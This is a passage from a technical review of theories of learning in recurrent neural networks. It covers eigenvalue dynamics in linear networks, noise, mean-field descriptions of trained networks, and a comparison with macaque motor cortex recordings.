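The sum $u+v$ grows and the difference $u-v$ shrinks, so the two vectors align. For $c_* = 0.1$ and $g = 0.01$, they reach a length of order one after about 5 units of training time. Meanwhile $J$ gains a rank-one part along the same direction, and one of its eigenvalues leaves the disk of random eigenvalues.

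From then on, two numbers describe the network: the common length $a$ of $u$ and $v$, and the decay rate $c$ of activity along the learned direction. The outlying eigenvalue of $J$ is $1-c$, and $f(t) = a^2e^{-ct}$. Inserting this into the loss gives

$$\frac{da}{ds} = a\left[\frac{1}{c+c_*}-\frac{a^2}{2c}\right], \qquad \frac{dc}{ds} = a^2\left[\frac{a^2}{4c^2}-\frac{1}{(c+c_*)^2}\right].$$

The decay rate starts near 1, the rate of a neuron's own leak, and ends at $c_*$. In a simulation with 250 neurons and $g = c_* = 0.2$, the outlying eigenvalue closely followed these equations.

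The equations also explain why networks that learn long memories often show no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. If we hold $a$ at 1, $dc/ds \approx -3/(4c^2)$ while $c$ is much larger than $c_*$, so $c^3 = 1-\frac94s$. The memory time $1/c$ takes 0.39 units of training time to grow from 1 to 2, and only another 0.06 to reach 10. A slower mode affects the output for longer, so the gradient becomes steeper as the memory lengthens.

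This steepness is a problem for gradient descent with finite steps. At the solution, the second derivative of the loss with respect to $c$ is $1/(4c_*^3)$, so the step size must stay below $8c_*^3$. This limit is 0.008 for a memory of 10 time constants and 0.000008 for one of 100.

More complicated targets are much harder to analyze. To learn a decaying oscillation $e^{-c_*t}\cos\omega_*t$, the network needs a pair of outlying eigenvalues at $1-c_*\pm i\omega_*$. When the initial weights are very small, one eigenvalue emerges along the negative real axis, then a second. The two collide and move off the axis as a pair. A network of two neurons reproduces the later stages, but only if the pair starts well outside the random disk. With three target timescales, the outlying eigenvalues collide and separate repeatedly, and Bordelon and colleagues have no theory for their paths.

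### What the random weights can already do

With larger initial weights, a network may not have to change $J$ at all. A signal that has passed through $k$ connections contributes $e^{-t}\,\frac{t^k}{k!}\,J^ku$ to the state. In a large random network, the vectors $J^ku$ are nearly perpendicular and have length $g^k$ if $u$ has length one. The target has a similar expansion:

$$e^{-c_*t} = e^{-t}\sum_k\frac{(1-c_*)^k\,t^k}{k!}.$$

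The readout therefore needs a component of size $[(1-c_*)/g]^k$ along the $k$-th vector, and its squared length is

$$|v|^2 = \sum_k\left(\frac{1-c_*}{g}\right)^{2k} = \frac{1}{1-(1-c_*)^2/g^2}.$$

The squared length is finite only if $1-g < c_* < 1+g$, that is, if $1-c_*$ lies inside the initial disk of eigenvalues. At $g = 0.9$, it is 4.8 for $c_* = 0.2$ and 45 for $c_* = 0.11$, and it diverges at $c_* = 0.1$.

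Bordelon and colleagues derive the same threshold from dynamical mean-field theory. For a linear network that receives one brief pulse, the equation of the 1988 theory has the exact solution

$$C(t,t') = e^{-t-t'}\,I_0\big(2g\sqrt{tt'}\big),$$

where $I_0$ is a modified Bessel function. This function also determines the neural tangent kernel, which predicted the loss of lazily trained networks of 4,000 neurons. When they trained all the weights in networks of 250 neurons with $g = 0.7$, $J$ changed more once $1-c_*$ exceeded 0.7. The increase was gradual, as one would expect for small networks and a limited training time.

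### Noise in the neurons

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics*, added noise to the neurons of this model. The loss then also includes the variance that the noise causes in the output. Without noise, any direction in state space can carry the memory, and the initial values of $u$ and $v$ determine which one does. Noise that is stronger in some directions than in others removes this freedom. Along a direction with noise variance $\sigma^2$ per unit time, the weights initially grow at the rate

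$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{4}+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^4}{16}+\frac{1}{(1+c_*)^2}}.$$

For $c_* = 0.1$, this is 0.91 without noise and 0.69 at $\sigma^2 = 1$. After five units of training time, weights in the quiet direction have grown three times as much as weights in the noisy one. Smaller initial weights lengthen this phase, so the network selects the quietest direction more completely.

Noise also makes the read-in weights $u$ and readout weights $v$ unequal in length. The signal depends on the product of their lengths, but the noise reaches the output only through $v$. Shrinking $v$ and enlarging $u$ can therefore reduce the noise in the output while preserving the signal, and this continues without limit unless the loss penalizes large weights. With a penalty $\frac\kappa2(|u|^2+|v|^2)$, producing no output becomes optimal when the noise is too large. For $c_* = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.2$, this happens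 at $\sigma^2 = 2.15$.

If training changes only $J$, while $u$ and $v$ keep length one, noise shortens the memory instead. The best decay rate is

$$c = \frac{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}{2-\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\;c_*,$$

which is $2.4\,c_*$ at $\sigma^2 = 1$ and diverges at $\sigma^2 = 3$.

### A theory of the trained state

A linear network can neither be chaotic nor generate a pattern by itself. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* (Clark, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) develops a mean-field theory for nonlinear networks that can do both. The theory describes the network after training, but not how it changes during training.

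Their network is the standard one, with trainable input weights and outputs

$$y_a(t) = \frac{1}{\gamma N}\sum_i V_{ia}\,\phi(x_i(t)).$$

The parameter $\gamma$ has the same role as $\gamma_0$ in feedforward networks. When $\gamma$ is near zero, the network is a reservoir, and larger values force the recurrent weights to adapt. Schuessler and colleagues had already observed this effect of the readout's size in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, focusing on the two extremes.

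Training combines gradient descent with weight decay and added noise. After a long time, the weights follow a fixed probability distribution. If the noise is weak, this is the distribution of independent Gaussian weights restricted to those that produce the target. The theory therefore describes the properties of random networks that solve the task.

Two probabilities determine the answer. The first is the probability that random weights produce a population autocorrelation $C$, which has the form $e^{-NS_0(C)}$, where $S_0$ comes from the path integral for random networks. The second is the probability that a random readout turns this activity into the target $y^*$. The output of a random readout is Gaussian with covariance $C/(\gamma^2N)$, so this probability is roughly $\exp[-\frac{N\gamma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(C^{-1}C_y)]$, with $C_y(t,t') = \sum_ay_a^*(t)\,y_a^*(t')$. For large $N$,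 the trained network has the $C$ that minimizes

$$S(C) = S_0(C) + \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\big(C^{-1}C_y\big).$$

The second term is large when the neurons have little activity in the temporal patterns that the target requires.

In the random network, the conjugate field $\hat C$ is zero. Training makes it nonzero, because the weights are no longer independent of the activity they produce. Each possible response of a neuron then receives an extra weight

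$$\exp\Big[\frac12\iint\hat C(t,t')\,\phi(x(t))\,\phi(x(t'))\,dt\,dt'\Big],$$

so responses that are useful for the task become more common. For this reason, the neurons' responses have a Gaussian distribution in the reservoir and a non-Gaussian one after the recurrent weights have adapted. In both cases, different neurons are independent samples from the same distribution.

As in feedforward networks, each weight changes very little, but together the changes are coherent enough to pull eigenvalues out of the random disk.

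For linear networks in a steady regime, the minimum has a closed form. If $r(\omega)$ is $\gamma^2$ times the ratio of the target's power to the input's power at frequency $\omega$, the power of the network's activity relative to the input is

$$\frac{1+2g^2r+\sqrt{1+4(1+\omega^2)\,r}}{2\,(1+\omega^2-g^2-g^4r)}.$$

Clark and colleagues use a white-noise input and a target whose power is concentrated around $\omega = 1$. At $g = 0.5$, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 3 increases the relative power at $\omega = 1$ from 0.57 to 5.9. The relative power at zero frequency, where the target has little power, rises only from 1.33 to 1.48. In a nonlinear network, learning also has to suppress the harmonics that $\phi$ generates and the task does not need.

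### From chaos to a repeating pattern

Clark and colleagues then trained nonlinear networks that received no input to produce one period of a sine and a cosine, lasting 10 time constants. They used gains above one, for which the reservoir is chaotic. After training, they let the networks run for 50 time constants to see whether the pattern would repeat.

All the networks reproduced the period they were trained on, but only those with a large enough $\gamma$ continued it. To see why, consider the output that the theory predicts at a later time:

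$$y(t) = \sum_{t',t''}C(t,t')\,(C^{-1})_{t't''}\,y^*(t''),$$

where $t'$ and $t''$ run over the training period. In a chaotic network, $C(t,t')$ decays with the lag, so the predicted output decays to zero soon after the training period ends. When $\gamma$ is large, the activity returns to the same state after each period. A network without input must then repeat itself indefinitely, since its present state determines its future.

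The critical $\gamma$ at which the activity changes from chaos to a limit cycle increases with $g$. The theory accurately predicted this boundary, and its autocorrelation functions closely matched simulations of 2,500 neurons on both sides of the boundary. As $\gamma$ grows, the participation ratio first rises, because the learned oscillation adds to the chaotic activity, and then falls toward two as the oscillation becomes dominant. In the trained weights, a pair of complex eigenvalues moves farther out of the random disk as $\gamma$ grows.

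The training period is short compared with the time over which chaos amplifies errors. At $g = 2$, the bound $\lambda \le 0.19$ for the random network implies that backpropagated signals grow on average by less than a factor of seven in 10 time constants. The experiment therefore does not test whether gradient descent can train chaotic networks on tasks long enough for gradients to explode.

### Comparison with motor cortex

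Clark and colleagues also applied the model to recordings from a macaque that made 27 different reaching movements. Networks of 1,024 neurons had to produce the electrical activity of eight arm muscles. They received a signal to hold still that ended before the movement, and six numbers that specified the reach, taken from the monkey's neural activity during preparation.

Networks at every $\gamma$ produced accurate muscle activity, with somewhat larger errors when both $g$ and $\gamma$ were small, but their internal activity differed. The researchers compared it with simultaneous recordings from primary motor and dorsal premotor cortex, within 400 milliseconds of the start of the movement. Reservoirs matched the recordings poorly. Similarity rose steeply as $\gamma$ increased from zero, and for most gains above one it peaked at a $\gamma$ of order 0.1 and then declined. The size of the decline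 depended on the measure of similarity, so it is a less reliable result than the improvement over the reservoir.

Individual neurons showed the same pattern. In a reservoir with $g = 1$, a neuron responded in nearly the same way during all 27 reaches, while neurons in the monkey and in networks with intermediate $\gamma$ responded differently to different reaches. Removing an outlying eigenvalue from a trained network made its output much worse, especially if the eigenvalue had a large imaginary part, but removing one from the random disk had almost no effect.

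Clark and colleagues conclude that motor cortex may be largely random, with a small amount of learned structure. They suggest that evolution and learning favor such circuits because training a readout needs only local information, while training recurrent weights requires sending errors backward in time, which is hard for a biological circuit.

The evidence for this picture is suggestive, but it comes from only one monkey and one kind of movement. The mean-field equations took too much computation and were too unstable to solve for this task, so the comparison relies on trained networks rather than on the theory's predictions. The value 0.1 is also meaningful only relative to the amplitude of the target. In $S(C)$, $\gamma$ appears only in the product $\gamma^2C_y$, so doubling the target's amplitude has the same effect as doubling $\gamma$. The networks have neither separate excitatory and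 inhibitory neurons nor local wiring, so the comparison cannot determine how much of that structure the cortex contains.

### Initial chaos and the learning regime

In the linear theory, stronger initial weights give a network more timescales, so its recurrent weights need to change less. In *Transition to chaos separates learning regimes and relates to measure of consciousness*, Mastrovito, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect in nonlinear networks. They trained networks of 198 neurons to recognize handwritten digits presented one row of pixels at a time, and varied the initial gain from 0.5 to 5.

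Networks with an initial gain below the onset of chaos learned low-dimensional representations, and their recurrent weights changed substantially. Above the onset, learning became lazier. Slightly chaotic networks still reached high accuracy, and in fewer passes through the data than networks below the onset, but they lost more accuracy when noise was added to the neurons at test time. At much higher gains, learning largely failed. In most networks, the Kaplan–Yorke dimension after training exceeded ten, the number of digit classes, once the initial gain reached the onset of chaos.

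It is less clear whether the onset of chaos is a sharp boundary between rich and lazy learning. As the gain increased, the total change in the recurrent weights fell smoothly through the transition, but the change in the readout weights peaked there. Training moved the largest Lyapunov exponent toward zero from both sides, although only slightly in strongly chaotic networks.

Besides the initial gain, $\gamma$ and the rank of the initial weights also matter. In experiments by Clark and colleagues, networks with the same $g > 1$ stayed chaotic or became ordered depending on $\gamma$. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) builds on an earlier finding that learning is richer when the initial rank is low and lazier when it is high. It adds that networks with a high initial rank already separate the task's categories better before training, so a small change during learning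 does not mean that the final representation is poor.

### Shared weights and separate weights

*A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) also describes the trained state. Clark and colleagues consider its formalism largely the same as their own. Bauer and colleagues use networks that run in discrete steps without a leak, and compare a recurrent network with a deep one that has separate weights for each step. The equations differ only in that the recurrent network's random input is correlated between steps.

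Clark and colleagues write that this framework has no counterpart to $\gamma$, but the framework does include the variance $v$ of the readout weights, which enters the equations in the same way as $1/\gamma^2$. The difference is mainly in what the two groups chose to vary.

On tasks typical of deep networks, where the input arrives at the first step and only the last output matters, trained recurrent and deep networks have identical kernels if the learning signals are weak. Above a critical signal strength, the recurrent network's states at different steps become correlated and one or more eigenvalues of its weight matrix leave the random disk, but nothing similar happens in the deep network.

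For a linear network with three hidden steps, one training example and very little noise, the threshold can be found by hand. Suppose that the input has size one and that the weights have unit variance in the theory's scaling. As long as the steps are uncorrelated, the mean squared states are $A$, $A^2$ and $A^3$, where a label $y$ determines $A$ through

$$A^4-A^3 = y^2.$$

Expanding the theory's objective for small correlations between steps shows that the uncorrelated solution becomes unstable at $A = 2$, and therefore at $y^2 = 8$. Simulations with 2,048 neurons closely matched the predicted transition.

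These correlations are useful when the task extends over time. Bauer and colleagues trained both kinds of network on a sinusoidal sequence but supplied the correct output at only some of the steps. The recurrent network filled in the missing steps after receiving a few correct outputs. The deep network produced values near zero at the missing steps because its states at different steps remained uncorrelated. The deep network can represent every function that the recurrent network can, and more, so the recurrent network's advantage comes from its restriction to a single matrix. Weight sharing alone is not enough, since the chaotic networks of Clark and colleagues also use one matrix at all times but failed to continue the sine wave when $\gamma$ was small.

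### The outcome of training and the path to it

Bauer and colleagues object that theories of the learning process require either strong simplifications or complicated expressions, which is a fair description of the work so far. The theory of learning to integrate assumes a linear network, small initial weights and one timescale. Vaidya follows learning in a nonlinear chaotic network, but only the readout changes.

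A full dynamical mean-field theory would have to track the feature kernels, gradient kernels and response functions that Huang and Deng list for feedforward networks, but each argument would include both an activity time and a training time. With 100 steps of each and a single input, every kernel is a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns and takes up 800 megabytes. For the 27 reaches of the macaque task, each kernel would take up almost 600 gigabytes. Bordelon and colleagues still regard such a theory as the natural way to include the interaction between the outlying eigenvalues and the random disk, which their reduced equations ignore.

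Describing only the outcome of training avoids this difficulty, but it cannot explain a long plateau before a sudden improvement or determine how long training takes. It also assumes that training with weight decay and independent noise has reached its final distribution. Both groups trained their simulated networks with such noise, so the close agreement between simulation and theory does not show that ordinary gradient descent ends in the same state. Both theories allow a nonlinear $\phi$, but most of the results Bauer and colleagues derive by hand are for linear networks.

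Some recent work on nonlinear networks follows the course of training without a full mean-field theory. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) focuses on the moments in training when the type of activity changes, such as when a new attractor appears. It measures the neural tangent kernel of a finite network throughout training and uses a peak in the kernel's size, or a drop in its effective rank, to detect sudden rich learning. These signals can also be measured when the network's input changes over time, which makes the usual analysis of fixed points and their stability harder to apply.
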